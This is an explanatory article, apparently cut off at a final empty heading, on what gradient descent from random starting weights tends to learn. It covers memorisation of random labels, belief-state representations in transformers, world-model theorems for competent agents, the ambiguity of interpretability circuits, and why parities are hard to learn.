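# Which algorithms gradient descent can find: how low training loss and a random start constrain what a neural network computes

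## What does it mean for gradient descent to find an algorithm?

A neural network is a mathematical formula with many adjustable constants, called weights. Engineers choose the form of the formula, and a training procedure adjusts the weights until the network's outputs match a collection of examples. Almost all current networks, including the language models behind chatbots, are trained with some version of stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which starts from random weights and repeatedly changes them by small amounts. Nobody writes down the steps by which the finished network turns an input into an output. Those steps result from training, and the same formula with other weights would carry out different ones. Two networks can match the examples equally well and still give different outputs on every new input, so it matters which of the formula's possible procedures training tends to find.

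### Networks, loss and the update rule

*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) breaks a deep learning system into an architecture, a dataset, a task and a learning rule.

The multilayer perceptron (MLP) is the simplest architecture in common use. With one hidden layer, it computes v·σ(Wx + b) + β, where x is the input and W, b, v and β are the weights. Each hidden neuron uses one row of W to take a weighted sum of the inputs, adds the corresponding entry of b, and applies a fixed function σ to the result. A popular choice for σ is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero.

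A transformer, the architecture of today's language models, works on a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). In its attention layers, each position takes a weighted average of information from other positions, with weights that depend on the content of both positions. Each layer has several "heads" that compute such averages in parallel. Small MLPs between the attention layers process each position separately.

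The task enters through the training loss L, a single number for how badly the network does on its training examples: for instance, the average squared difference between its outputs and the right answers. The gradient ∇L lists, for each weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight alone rose. SGD steps the other way:

θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η∇L(θ(t))

Here θ(t) stands for all the weights after t steps, and the learning rate η sets the size of each step. The method is "stochastic" because each step estimates the gradient from a small random batch of examples.

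The rule needs a starting point θ(0). This is usually set by random initialisation, which draws each weight independently from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and a chosen spread. Some randomness is necessary because if two neurons in a layer began with identical weights, they would receive identical gradients at every step and stay identical.

Simon and colleagues point out that researchers can record every weight, gradient and loss value, and that the difficulty is that these interact in complex ways.

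### Function, algorithm and circuit

There are eight possible three-bit inputs, and so 2⁸ = 256 ways to assign each input an output of 0 or 1. Each assignment is a function. One function copies the first bit. Another takes the majority, outputting 1 when at least two of the bits are 1. These two functions agree on six inputs and disagree only on 011 and 100. If we train a network on the six, four functions fit the data perfectly, one for each way of assigning outputs to the other two inputs.

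| Function | Output on 011 | Output on 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the first bit | 0 | 1 |
| Majority | 1 | 0 |
| First bit and at least one other | 0 | 0 |
| First bit, or both of the others | 1 | 1 |

The training loss doesn't determine which of the four the network learns. Neither does the network's capacity, since a single neuron that compares a weighted sum with a threshold can represent any of them.

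An algorithm is the internal procedure that produces a function, and one function can have many. For example, a network can compute the majority of three bits by counting. If s is the sum of the bits, then ReLU(s − 1) − ReLU(s − 2) equals 0 when s is 0 or 1, and 1 when s is 2 or 3. This takes two hidden neurons. A network can also compute majority by checking pairs. The neuron ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) outputs 1 only when the first two bits are both 1. Two similar neurons check the other pairs, and a fourth subtracts 2·ReLU(s − 2) so that the output for 111 is 1 instead of 3. This network gives the same answers as the first on all eight inputs.

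Deleting a neuron shows that the two networks compute their outputs differently. Without the neuron for the first pair, the pair-checking network fails on 110 and 111 but still gets the other six inputs right. Without its first neuron, the counting network fails on all four inputs that have a majority of ones. The intact networks also give different outputs outside the eight inputs. When all three input values are 0.5, the counting network outputs 0.5 and the pair-checking network outputs 0.

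*Deep learning as program synthesis*, an essay posted on the forum LessWrong in January 2026, proposes a criterion for whether a computation has enough structure to be called an algorithm. It defines a program as something composed of simple pieces, each of which takes in only a few of the inputs. A piece that could take in every input at once would amount to a lookup table, which stores an answer for every case. The criterion rules out little when the input is three bits, since three inputs are already few, but with a million pixels it separates a method from a stored list. The essay treats the question as unsettled, because a network's pieces depend on continuous weights and are not labelled.

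The third term is circuit, which means the particular neurons and connections that carry out an algorithm in a given network. Researchers look for circuits by removing parts of the network and checking whether the remainder still behaves like the whole. Many different circuits in the same network can pass this check. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, using networks small enough to search exhaustively. They trained an MLP with two hidden layers of three neurons on XOR, the function that outputs 1 when exactly one of two bits is 1. XOR itself has 56 distinct formulas built from AND, OR and NOT at the depth they allowed. In the single trained network, they found 85 circuits that each reproduced XOR perfectly, and each circuit could be interpreted as logic gates in an average of about 536 consistent ways.

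So the tests that interpretability researchers currently apply may not identify a single algorithm as the one a network uses. Méloux and colleagues caution that their networks are toys, very different from language models, but they argue that anyone who expects the ambiguity to vanish at scale should demonstrate it. The ambiguity persisted in a somewhat larger network trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones, where the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. Claims about which function a network computes are therefore more secure than claims about which algorithm it uses, because anyone can check the function by running the network.

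### Many weights, one function

Many different settings of the weights can also implement the same algorithm. Reordering the hidden neurons of an MLP, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, doesn't change the output, because a sum does not depend on the order of its terms. When σ is ReLU, multiplying a neuron's incoming weights and constant by any positive number α and dividing its outgoing weight by α also leaves the output unchanged. *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) shows that a layer of d neurons has d! orderings (3,628,800 for ten neurons) and one free scale factor per neuron.

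Transformers have the same freedoms and more. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) describes how one can permute whole attention heads, or apply any invertible matrix to the weights on one side of the attention calculation and undo it on the other. For MLPs that use the smooth function tanh instead of ReLU, mathematicians have proved that, under certain conditions, reorderings and sign flips account for all the redundancy. ReLU networks have redundancy beyond reordering and rescaling. For example, a neuron with zero incoming weight outputs zero whether its constant is 0 or −1, and neither operation turns one setting into the other.

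Many different settings of the weights therefore compute the same function. Settings that differ only by reordering can be treated as one, because a start that draws every weight in a layer from the same distribution favours no ordering over another. Rescaling matters, however, because it can change the effect of a gradient step. For example, a network with one ReLU neuron, incoming weight w and outgoing weight a, maps an input of 1 to an output of 1 both when w = 1 and a = 1 and when w = 10 and a = 0.1. If the target is 2 and the loss is half the squared error, one gradient step at a learning rate of 0.01 moves the first output to about 1.02 and the second to about 2.00. The two settings then compute different functions, which is why the scale of the starting weights can influence where training ends.

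### Three nested sets

The outermost set contains every function the network can represent with some setting of its weights. For a modest MLP on three bits, that is all 256 Boolean functions of the input. Abbe and Sandon (2020), in *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning*, cite the standard result that a network of size on the order of T² can express any Boolean function that a computer evaluates in T steps, so every efficient program fits inside a network of reasonable size.

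Inside it lies the set of representable functions that also have low training loss. In the three-bit example it has four members.

The innermost set contains the low-loss functions that training from random weights reaches. It can be much smaller than the middle set, and its boundary is hard to locate because it depends on the path that training takes. The sets are nested only for successful runs, since training can also stall at a high loss and leave the network outside the middle set. Learning theorists have studied the gap between the outer and innermost sets for some time. *On the Learnability of Deep Random Networks* (2019), for example, distinguishes whether a network that computes a function exists from whether a method such as gradient descent can learn that function in reasonable time.

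The same three sets exist for algorithms. Counting and pair-checking both belong to the outer and middle sets. A network that has learned to compute majority may use either algorithm, a mixture of the two, or something else.

### What counts as findable

Whether gradient descent can find a function depends on where training starts, so a definition of "findable" has to restrict the starting weights. Someone who already knows the target can set the weights to compute it before any training. Requiring that the weights be chosen without reference to the target is still not restrictive enough. Abbe and Sandon proved that one can construct such weights so that SGD on single examples imitates any efficient learning algorithm. In effect, the initial weights contain a learning program, and SGD runs it. From such a start, SGD can learn everything that any efficient method can learn from examples, including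 parities (whether the number of ones among certain bits is odd), which are a standard example of what gradient descent from random weights fails to learn.

Requiring a random start rules out that trick but leaves another problem. A Gaussian distribution gives every region of weight space some probability, so if a network can represent a function with a little room for error in the weights, enough random draws will eventually produce weights that compute it before any training. If unlimited redraws were allowed, nearly every representable function would count as findable. Requiring success from every start, however, is too strict. If the two-neuron network for majority starts with Gaussian weights and constants, all eight numbers in its first layer are negative in one start out of 256. Both neurons then output zero on every input, every gradient except that of the final constant is zero,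 and the network can only learn a constant answer.

A usable definition has to specify the amount of training and the probability of success. For a given architecture and distribution of starting weights, a function is findable if training on m examples for T steps produces a network that computes it up to a stated error, with at least a stated probability over the random draws. Calling an algorithm findable also requires showing that the trained network uses it. Theorems about failure have similar conditions. For example, the main result of *An initial alignment between neural network and target is needed* (2022) concerns networks of polynomial size, independent random starting weights and a polynomial number of noisy gradient steps.

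Edelman, Goel and colleagues (2023), in *Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning*, measured findability in this sense. Across roughly 200,000 training runs on sparse parities, in which only a few unknown bits matter, they varied the width of an MLP from 10 to 100,000 neurons and the dataset from 100 to 1,000,000 examples. For each combination, they trained 50 networks and recorded the percentage that succeeded. Wider networks succeeded with fewer examples, so extra width could make up for less data. Edelman and colleagues also treat luck as a resource, like data, width and time. This is reasonable because if one run in twenty succeeds, 50 independent runs have about a 92% chance of producing at least one success.

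The probability also matters beyond small puzzles. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on sums of up to 35 digits, using hundreds of random seeds (numbers that fix the random choices in a run), and tested them on 40 digits. At many sizes, runs with the same training data and settings split into two clusters, one that handled the longer sums and one that mostly failed. Larger networks landed in the successful cluster more often. No single-layer network managed the longer sums, even though accuracy on the training lengths was perfect.

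Language models show a similar pattern. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, examined Pythia models at five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten random starts for each size. On a task that required repeating an earlier string, some of the smaller models never learned to do this while others of the same size did. At 160 million parameters and above, all ten models of each size succeeded. These models are small by current standards. For the largest models, the probability of success is mostly theoretical, because hardly anyone can afford to train the same model many times.

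All of this concerns training from random weights. Fine-tuning, the further training that turns a general language model into an assistant or a specialist, starts from weights that earlier training has already shaped, and Abbe and Sandon's results show how much the starting weights can matter. A function that gradient descent can't reach from random weights may be easy to reach from trained ones. Some experiments mix the two kinds of start. To test larger models without training them from scratch, Zhao and colleagues took pretrained Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, randomised only the final attention layer and the output layer, and trained them further from 80 such starts. When a tenth of the new data came from a multiple-choice exam, the smaller model's runs split into two clusters, one of which never learned the answer format, while the larger model learned it in every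 run. This is good evidence that chance still matters in real language models, but most of the weights in those runs were pretrained.

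## What does low training loss alone force a network to compute?

In the three-bit example, four functions fitted the training data perfectly. For inputs the size of a photograph, vastly more functions could do so. How much low training loss constrains what real networks compute depends on whether they have enough capacity to fit their data in arbitrary ways.

### Fitting random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, answered this question for the image classifiers of their time. They trained several standard networks on CIFAR10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. Then they replaced each label with a random one and trained the same networks again, with the same learning rate and other settings. Random labels have no connection to the images, so a network can fit them only by memorising them.

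| Network | Weights | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1.65 million | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| AlexNet | 1.39 million | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| MLP, three hidden layers | 1.74 million | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |
| MLP, one hidden layer | 1.21 million | 50.51% | 99.34% | 10.61% |

All four networks reached 100% training accuracy on the true labels. Training on random labels took only a small constant factor longer. On ImageNet, a much larger collection with 1,000 classes, a network learned 95.2% of about a million random labels. A penalty on large weights usually did not prevent memorisation, but AlexNet failed to fit the random labels when trained with one.

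These results were surprising because learning theory had explained good test performance by limits on what a model can fit. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) points out that if the networks could in practice reach only simple functions, their training error on random labels should have stayed high.

Zhang and colleagues also randomised only some of the labels, and the networks still fitted all of them. A network trained this way gives the right answer on every image whose label is intact and a wrong answer on most of the others, although all the images come from the same source. Gradient descent can therefore find weights that classify thousands of correctly labelled images perfectly but misclassify thousands of similar ones.

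Memorisation doesn't need many weights. Zhang and colleagues proved that a network with one hidden layer and 2n + d weights can produce any outputs on n distinct inputs of d numbers each. One way to build it is to choose a direction a for which the products a·x differ across all n inputs, and to sort the inputs by this product. Then give hidden neuron j a threshold bⱼ just below the j-th product, so that the network computes

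f(x) = Σⱼ wⱼ ReLU(a·x − bⱼ)

Only the first neuron is active on the first input, so w₁ alone sets that output. The second input activates the first two neurons, and w₂ is chosen to correct the second output. Repeating this for each remaining input fits all n outputs, using d numbers for a, n thresholds and n output weights. For CIFAR10's 50,000 training images, with 3,072 numbers each, the total is 103,072, less than a tenth of the number of weights in any network in the table.

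### Prediction over a whole distribution

Low loss forces much more when it holds on average over a rich distribution of inputs instead of a fixed list. Language models train by predicting the next token, and their loss is minus the logarithm of the probability they gave to the token that came. If P is the true distribution and Q is the model's, the expected loss splits into two parts:

expected loss = H + Σₕ P(h) · KL(P(·|h) ‖ Q(·|h))

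The sum runs over histories h, the tokens so far. H is the loss that no predictor can avoid, because the data are partly random. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's prediction is from the true distribution, and is zero only when the two are equal. If the model's loss exceeds H by ε, the divergence after history h is at most ε/P(h). For an excess of 0.01 bits, the limit is 0.1 bits after a history that makes up a tenth of the data. After a history with a frequency of one in a million, it is 10,000 bits, which rules out almost nothing. This is one way sequence models can predict well without learning the true laws behind their data.

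Good prediction also restricts which histories a network can treat alike. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a process that emits a 0, then a 1, then a random bit, and repeats. The process is a hidden Markov model, meaning that its tokens depend on a state the observer can't see. Its three states, S₀, S₁ and S_R, are named for what it will emit next.

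An observer who joins at a random moment starts with the belief (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) over these states. Suppose the first token is a 1. State S₁ would certainly have emitted it and S_R would have done so half the time, so the two explanations have weights 1/3 and 1/6. The process then moves on, from S₁ to S_R or from S_R to S₀. After rescaling so that the weights add to one, the new belief is (1/3, 0, 2/3). In general, if T⁽ˣ⁾ is the matrix whose entries give the probability of emitting token x and moving from one state to another, Bayes' rule turns a belief η into

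η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾**1**)

where multiplying by **1**, a column of ones, adds up the entries.

| History | Belief in S₀, S₁, S_R | Probability that the next token is 0 |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1/3, 0, 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 0 | 1/3, 2/3, 0 | 1/3 |
| 10 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 1/2 |
| 01 | 0, 0, 1 | 1/2 |
| 100 | 0, 1, 0 | 0 |
| 010 | 1, 0, 0 | 1 |

To reach the lowest possible loss, a predictor must distinguish the histories 10 and 01, even though both give the same prediction for the next token. Suppose the next token is 0. The token after that is certainly 1 if the history was 10 and certainly 0 if it was 01. A predictor that had kept only one shared state for the two histories would have to give the same answer in both cases. The cases are equally common, so its best answer is to give each token probability 1/2, for a loss of one bit where a perfect predictor's loss is zero.

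This argument holds strictly for a recurrent network, which carries a single state forward and discards the tokens. A transformer can look back at every earlier token, so it doesn't have to store the distinction when it reads 10 or 01. Shai and colleagues tested the hypothesis that it does.

### Belief states in trained transformers

A belief over three states can be plotted as a point in a triangle, where each corner represents certainty about one state. For some processes, the set of all reachable beliefs forms a fractal. Shai and colleagues trained a transformer on one such process, Mess3, which has three hidden states and three tokens. They looked for the fractal in the residual stream, the list of numbers at each position that every layer adds its output to. A linear regression that predicted the correct beliefs from the 64 numbers in the final layer closely reproduced the fractal.

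Regression can find patterns that mean little, so the paper includes several checks. A map fitted on 20% of the data also worked on the other 80%. The fractal emerged gradually during training. A map fitted after shuffling the pairing between inputs and beliefs sent every point to the centre of the triangle.

A second process tested whether the network keeps distinctions that don't affect the next token. The process emits two random bits, then their XOR, and repeats, which gives 36 distinct beliefs, many with identical next-token predictions. The layers together contained the belief geometry, though no single layer did. Distances between the correct beliefs explained 95% of the variation in distances between the network's representations of them, while distances between next-token predictions explained 31%.

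Low loss does not force this linear layout. Shai and colleagues cite a transformer whose weights Rick Goldstein chose by hand, which solves the XOR process perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly. The layout is therefore evidence about gradient descent as well as about the task. How far it extends to language models is unclear. The experiments used processes with three to five hidden states and two or three tokens. Shai and colleagues expect that beliefs about natural language would need more dimensions than the residual stream has, so a network could only hold them in compressed form.

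These experiments also did not test whether the network applies Bayes' rule. In *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) examined the weights of one-layer transformers trained on Mess3 and found a different procedure. Bayes' rule updates the belief one token at a time, whereas an attention layer processes all earlier tokens in parallel. They showed that attention approximates the belief by starting from the long-run average and adding a correction for each earlier token, calculated independently of the others. In the network they studied most closely, the weight on a token was multiplied by about 0.55 for each further step back.

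Their formula's sum of corrections doesn't always give the right belief. In the 0-1-random process, it correctly gives (0, 0, 1) for the history 01. For 10 it gives (2/3, 2/3, −1/3), which isn't a set of probabilities because one number is negative. The right belief is (1/2, 1/2, 0). In the Mess3 transformers, the activations after the attention layer formed a fractal that differed from the correct one, and the correct one appeared only after the MLP. The task determined the network's final beliefs, but the architecture affected how the network computed them.

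### What competent agents must encode

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that an agent able to reach enough different goals encodes how its environment works, even though it only has to rank its options rather than make predictions.

The environment has finitely many states, and action a in state s leads to state s′ with a fixed probability P. The agent observes the state fully, has at least two actions, and can get from any state to any other. Its goal is either a sequence of up to n sub-goals or a choice between several such sequences. A deterministic policy maps the goal and the history so far to an action. The central assumption is that the agent is competent, meaning that for every such goal, its probability of success is at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent.

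From the policy alone, one can then compute an estimate of every transition probability P, with an error of at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the bound is about 0.11 when n is 51 and about 0.03 when n is 501. An agent that usually fails must still encode accurate probabilities if its goals are long enough.

The proof estimates transition probabilities from the agent's choices. Suppose an action moves the agent from s to s′ with probability 0.3, and count each such move as a success. An ideal agent has the goal of trying this action 100 times and getting either at most r successes or more than r. It can pursue either alternative, and we assume its actions reveal which one it chose. The median number of successes is 30, so "more than r" is likelier when r is 29 or less, and "at most r" is likelier when r is 30 or more. An observer who raises r from zero and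 sees the agent switch at 30 can infer that the probability is about 0.3. An imperfect agent may switch a little early or late, which makes the estimate less precise.

This result depends on long goals. Richens and colleagues also showed that the choices of an agent that is optimal only for immediate outcomes may provide no information about the probabilities, since the agent only has to identify the best action. The other assumptions seem stricter than necessary. In a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, the researchers trained agents that failed completely on some goals, and the recovered probabilities were still accurate on average.

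Richens and Everitt earlier proved a related theorem about changes in the environment, in *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024). They represent the world as a network of variables, with arrows from causes to effects. The agent makes one decision, which does not affect the other variables that determine its payoff, as when a classifier labels an image. An intervention changes the world by fixing a variable or applying some rule to its value. The theorem assumes that no single policy is best in every version of the world. It also assumes that the agent is told which intervention has occurred and chooses optimally under every such intervention and every random mixture of them. Except in a negligible set of finely tuned cases, the agent's choices then determine all the arrows and probabilities among the variables that influence its payoff. If the agent is slightly worse than optimal,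 the model recovered from its choices is approximate and may omit weak causal links.

The proof again looks for the point where the agent switches its guess. Suppose the agent earns 1 for correctly guessing a hidden bit Y, and fixing another bit X at 0 makes Y equal 1 with probability 0.8. The best guess is then 1, whereas under a second intervention that sets Y to 0, the best guess is 0. If the first intervention is applied with probability q and the second otherwise, Y is 1 with probability 0.8q. The agent switches its guess when this probability equals 0.5, at q = 0.625. An observer who knows the payoffs but not the 0.8 can calculate it from the switching point as 0.5/0.625. If the same procedure with X fixed at 1 gives a different probability, X must influence Y.

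Both theorems assume competence, a much stronger premise than low training loss. Low training loss is evidence of competence only to the extent that the training data cover the relevant goals or interventions. Richens and Everitt note that if the data don't determine the causal structure, no agent can learn it from them, so none can adapt as the theorem requires. The random-label experiment shows that low training loss implies little when the data cover only a finite set of cases.

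### From extractable information to an algorithm

These theorems leave open whether a capable agent plans by simulating the world. Suppose a perfect planner writes down its action for every goal and every history up to some length, and a second agent looks up its actions in this table. Both agents behave identically on these cases, so the extraction procedure recovers the same probabilities from both, although the second never simulates anything. Richens and colleagues accept that their theorem establishes only that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses one to plan.

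The theorems contain no premise about size, so ruling out the table as far too large for any real network requires an extra premise. That premise is reasonable, but it excludes only the crudest alternative, since a network could use many compact procedures that are neither a table nor a simulation.

Evidence that a network uses a representation has to come from inside the network. Richens and Everitt point to a GPT model trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. Researchers found a representation of the board in the model's activations, altered it, and saw the predicted moves change to fit the altered board. Richens and colleagues warn of circularity here, because an agent that responds correctly to every such edit already behaves like one with a causal model. Their objection applies more strongly to anyone who assumes the responses will be correct than to an experiment that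 measures them.

### Several algorithms can match one network

Interventions can show that a network uses some piece of information. Méloux and colleagues tested whether they can also single out one algorithm, using the XOR network in which they had counted 85 circuits. They tested whole algorithms that the network could be using, such as "at least one input is 1, but not both" or "the first without the second, or the second without the first". To test a candidate, a researcher assigns each of its intermediate steps to some neurons. The researcher then runs the algorithm on one input but replaces an intermediate value with the one from another input, makes the corresponding swap in the network's neurons, and compares the outputs. A candidate is perfect if its output matches the network's after every swap.

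Méloux and colleagues tried two candidate algorithms, and both passed perfectly. Together they had 159 distinct perfect assignments to neurons. In a larger set of networks trained on various logic gates, fewer than 2% had exactly one such assignment, and the median number rose from 8 to 3,700 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five.

Later work suggests that the ambiguity extends beyond toy networks, although its form may differ. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found structurally different but functionally interchangeable circuits in Pythia language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, so the uncertainty was more about where the computation happens than what it is. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of selected groups of neurons in pretrained language models from three families. Alternative circuits were common when a model's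 confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high.

There are also arguments for accepting some ambiguity. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) argues that interpretations can be compared meaningfully only at a fixed level of detail, and that we have to accept non-uniqueness as a result. Méloux and colleagues themselves consider the pragmatic position that an explanation is good enough if it lets people predict and control the network. That may be enough for many engineering purposes, but it is less satisfactory for predicting how a network will behave on unfamiliar inputs, where two algorithms that agree on every test so far could give different outputs.

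The ambiguity within one network is a separate issue from whether differently trained networks compute the same function in different ways, which researchers have debated for modular addition (addition that wraps around, as on a clock). Training a network on more tasks can reduce the ambiguity within it. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks of a fixed size on several logic gates at once, the number of valid explanations fell as they added gates, but only up to four gates.

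## Which functions can a network represent but not learn by gradient descent?

The best-studied example is parity. Each input is a string of d random bits, and its label is whether the number of ones in a fixed, hidden set S of positions is odd or even. The learner has to predict the label for new strings. Theorists usually write the bits as +1 and −1, with −1 standing for a one, so the parity of positions 2, 5 and 7 is the product x₂x₅x₇.

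A small network can represent any parity. Shoshani and Shamir (2025) point out in *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks* that one hidden layer is enough if it has one more ReLU neuron than there are positions in S. Each neuron adds up the bits in S, and the output weights turn the sum into a zigzag between +1 and −1. A little over d examples are also usually enough to determine S. Each example gives an equation in arithmetic modulo 2 (where 1 + 1 = 0), whose unknowns record which positions belong to S. Gaussian elimination, the standard method for simultaneous equations, solves these equations quickly.

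Gradient descent does much worse. *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah, 2017) trained networks with one hidden layer of 10d neurons on randomly chosen parities of d-bit inputs. Accuracy after a given number of steps fell as d grew, and at around 30 bits it was no better than guessing.

When the training set is fixed, a network can reach a low training loss without learning the function that produced the labels. Abbe and Sandon (2018), in *Provable limitations of deep learning*, drew 13 × 13 grids with each square black or white at random, and labelled each image by its parity, meaning whether the number of black squares was odd. An MLP with three hidden layers fit 1,000 such images but did no better than chance on new ones, so training had found a function other than parity that also fit the data.

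### Why the gradient barely depends on the target

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues explained the failure by asking how much the gradient would change if the hidden set were different. Let p(x) be the network's output, h the target function, and the loss half the average squared difference between them. Write gⱼ(x) for the rate at which the output on x changes with weight j. The gradient for that weight is

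E[p(x)gⱼ(x)] − E[h(x)gⱼ(x)]

where E means the average over inputs. The first term doesn't involve the target. Everything the gradient can reveal about h is in the second term, the correlation between h and gⱼ.

Any two different parities have zero correlation. Their product is the parity of the positions that belong to exactly one of the two sets, and this is +1 for half the inputs and −1 for the other half. The parities therefore behave like perpendicular axes of length one in a space of functions, and the correlation of gⱼ with each parity is its coordinate along that axis. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared coordinates can't add up to more than the squared length of gⱼ:

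Σₕ E[h(x)gⱼ(x)]² ≤ E[gⱼ(x)²]

So gⱼ may correlate strongly with a few parities or weakly with many, but it can't correlate strongly with most of them. If the family contains N targets, the average squared correlation is at most E[gⱼ²]/N. Adding up over all the weights gives

variance of the gradient across targets ≤ G²/N

where G² is an upper limit on the sum of the E[gⱼ²]. The bound holds for every architecture and every setting of the weights. Making the network wider or deeper changes only G.

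There are 2³⁰ parities on 30 bits, about 1.07 billion, so the part of the gradient that depends on the target has a typical size of at most G/32,768. Estimating the gradient from a batch of B random examples introduces an error of roughly G/√B. To make that error as small as the part that depends on the target, the batch would need about a billion examples, which is as many as there are different 30-bit strings.

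Suppose the learner knows that S contains exactly 3 of the 50 positions. The strings are longer, but there are only 50 · 49 · 48/6 = 19,600 candidates for S. The limit on the signal rises to G/140, and a batch of about 20,000 examples could be enough to detect a signal that size.

Small differences between gradients might accumulate over many steps, so the proof assumes that each gradient comes with some error ε. By Chebyshev's inequality, the gradient differs from a common value by more than ε for at most a fraction G²/(ε²N) of the targets. For the rest, the error can hide the difference, so that training takes the same step whatever the target is. With G = 1 and ε = 0.001, this fraction is about one in a thousand for 30 bits and one in a trillion for 60 bits. A million steps on 60 bits would then separate at most about one parity in a million from the rest.

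Gradient descent can fail to learn a function even without bad local minima, which are points where every small change raises the loss although better solutions exist elsewhere. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) illustrates this with a model that combines small tables of numbers along a binary tree. For parity, the model has no such minima among its minimum-norm solutions, yet gradient descent can't learn the class of parities in a reasonable number of steps. The paper describes a point at which the model has half-learned the parity of all the bits. A path from that point lowers the loss, but its difficulty, by the paper's measure, grows in proportion to the number of bits.

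### Statistical queries and cross-predictability

The argument is a version of an older one about statistical query learning, which Michael Kearns introduced in 1993. A statistical query learner chooses a function Φ(x, y) of an input and its label, with values between −1 and 1, and receives the average of Φ over the data, up to an error τ. It has no access to individual examples. Gradient descent on the average loss fits this description because each entry of the gradient is such an average. Gaussian elimination needs exact individual examples, so it is not a statistical query algorithm.

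Since a label is either +1 or −1, any query can be written as A(x) + y·B(x). The answer depends on the target only through its correlation with B, so the Pythagoras argument applies again. Kearns proved that learners limited to such queries need exponentially many of them for parities. For a parity of k bits out of d, *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) gives a lower limit on the order of dᵏ queries. By comparison, a few examples contain enough information to identify the parity. Each example rules out about half of the remaining candidates, so about 15 can narrow 19,600 sets down to one.

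Abbe and Sandon extended the argument to families whose members may correlate a little. Their measure, cross-predictability, is the average squared correlation between two targets F and F′ drawn independently from the family:

CP = E over F, F′ of (E[F(x)F′(x)])²

For parities, the correlation is 1 if the two draws coincide and 0 otherwise, so CP is one divided by the number of parities. That is about one in a billion for all parities on 30 bits, and 1/19,600 for three bits out of 50. Abbe and Sandon proved that noisy gradient descent reaches an accuracy of at most

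1/2 + (J/σ)(1/m + CP)^(1/4)

Here σ is the size of the random noise added to the weights at each step, and m is the number of fresh examples per step. J is the total length of the gradient steps the network would take if the labels were random. The bound is close to chance only if cross-predictability is low and the batch is large. It is uninformative with one example per step. One consequence is that full-gradient descent with a polynomial budget can learn randomly chosen products of k bits if and only if k stays fixed as d grows.

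Natural tasks probably don't have such low cross-predictability. Abbe and Sandon (2018) argue that the objects in a photograph correlate with whether it shows an outdoor scene, which correlates with whether the top left pixel is sky blue. A random network is likely to compute something slightly correlated with that pixel's colour, which gives training a place to start. They did not measure this. Barak and colleagues leave open how often tasks such as language modelling contain parity-like subproblems.

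### Noise, precision and memory

None of these impossibility results applies to exact gradient descent from arbitrary starting weights. Each adds a restriction:

| Method | Restriction | Result for parities on d bits |
|---|---|---|
| Full-gradient descent | Gaussian noise with variance at least 2^(−d/10) at each step; fewer than 2^(d/10) steps; learning rate and derivatives at most 2^(d/10) | Accuracy stays within 2^(−d/10) of chance |
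| SGD on single examples | On the order of log d bits of memory per weight; number of weights updated per step grows more slowly than d/log d; at most 2^(d/24) steps | Accuracy gains no fixed margin over chance |
| Minibatch SGD | Gradients rounded to precision ρ; batches much larger than log(d)/ρ² | No better than statistical queries |

The first two rows come from Abbe and Sandon and hold for sufficiently large d. For d = 1,000, the noise in the first row has a standard deviation of only about 10⁻¹⁵, far below the rounding error of 32-bit arithmetic, although rounding errors are not the random noise the theorem assumes. For d = 30, 2^(d/10) is 8, so the theorem would cover only runs of fewer than eight steps and can't explain the experiments at that size. The memory restriction in the second row stops the network from storing what it sees, because one step can't write as many bits as a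 single example contains.

Without such restrictions, SGD can learn parities from Abbe and Sandon's crafted starting weights, which contain a learning program. This works because the gradient on a single example depends on every bit of that example. With suitable starting weights, the network uses this dependence to store each example, and other parts of the network then run Gaussian elimination on the stored examples. The examples aren't averaged together, so their information doesn't cancel. The method tolerates more noise than full-gradient descent could, but it requires more than one hidden layer.

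*On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning* (Abbe, Kamath and colleagues, 2021) shows how large batches can be before this trick fails (third row of the table). If gradients are rounded to precision ρ and batches contain fewer than 1/(8ρ) examples, SGD on a suitable network can imitate any method that learns from examples. With gradients rounded to about 0.001, that allows batches of up to about 125. SGD becomes provably no stronger than statistical queries only when batches reach well into the millions. The trick can therefore work in principle at common batch sizes, but ordinary networks don't benefit because a random start is very unlikely to contain the program.

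### A single parity and two kinds of random start

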